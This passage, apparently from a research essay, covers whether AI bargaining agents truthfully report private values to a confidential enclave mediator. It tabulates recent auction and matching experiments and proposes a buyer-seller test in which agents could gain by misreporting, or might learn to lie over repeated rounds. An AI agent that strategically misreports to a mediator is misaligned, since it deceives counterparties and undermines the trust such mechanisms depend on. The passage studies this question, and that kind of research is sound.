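An enclave could relieve some of the pressure to misreport, because attestation can prove which model each side is using. Two companies could agree to admit only a model with a good record of honesty, so that neither has to fear that its honest agent will meet a strategic one. But that record would have to come from tests in which the model could gain by lying, and the companies could still give the model false limits.

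### The missing experiment

The existing experiments each lack part of what a test of the honesty constraint would need.

| Experiment | Published | Do agents supply the private information? | Can lying pay? | Is there a mediator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention in a simulated enclave (Bottazzi and Park) | March 2026 | Yes, by describing the invention | Not tested | No, only a claimed enclave |
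| Open bargaining (Bergemann and colleagues) | April 2026 | Only through their offers | Yes | No |
| Matching (Hoshino and colleagues) | June 2026 | Yes, as rankings | Under some rules | Yes |
| Second-price auction (Albayaydh and Zhao) | August 2026 | Yes, as bids | No | Yes |
| Sealed and rising-price auctions (Zhu and colleagues) | September 2026 | Yes, as bids | No | Yes |
| Sealed prices, three buyers and three sellers (Erdogan and colleagues) | 2026 | Yes, as prices | Yes | Yes |
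| Exchange of goods (Erdogan and colleagues) | 2026 | No, the mediator receives it | No | Yes |
| Expert services (Erlei and Meub) | 2026 | Only through treatment and price | Yes | No |

Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, in which one buyer's agent and one seller's agent each send a private value to a confidential mediator that applies a published rule under which lying is profitable. The reports would distinguish honesty from equilibrium play better than the gains would, because the total gain differs by only 16% between full honesty and the linear equilibrium. A buyer's agent with a value of 0.8 would report 0.8 if it was honest and about 0.62 if it followed the equilibrium. Researchers could vary the agents' goals, the evidence that the enclave is genuine and the explanation of the rule to see which of these affects the reports. They could also run many rounds, since a model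 that begins honestly might learn to misreport.

A fuller version would include the people who instruct the agents. Each person would learn their private value and write their agent's instructions, knowing that the agent will report to a mediator. The researchers could then compare the value the person received, the limit they wrote down and the number the agent reported, to see whether the person or the agent had lied.
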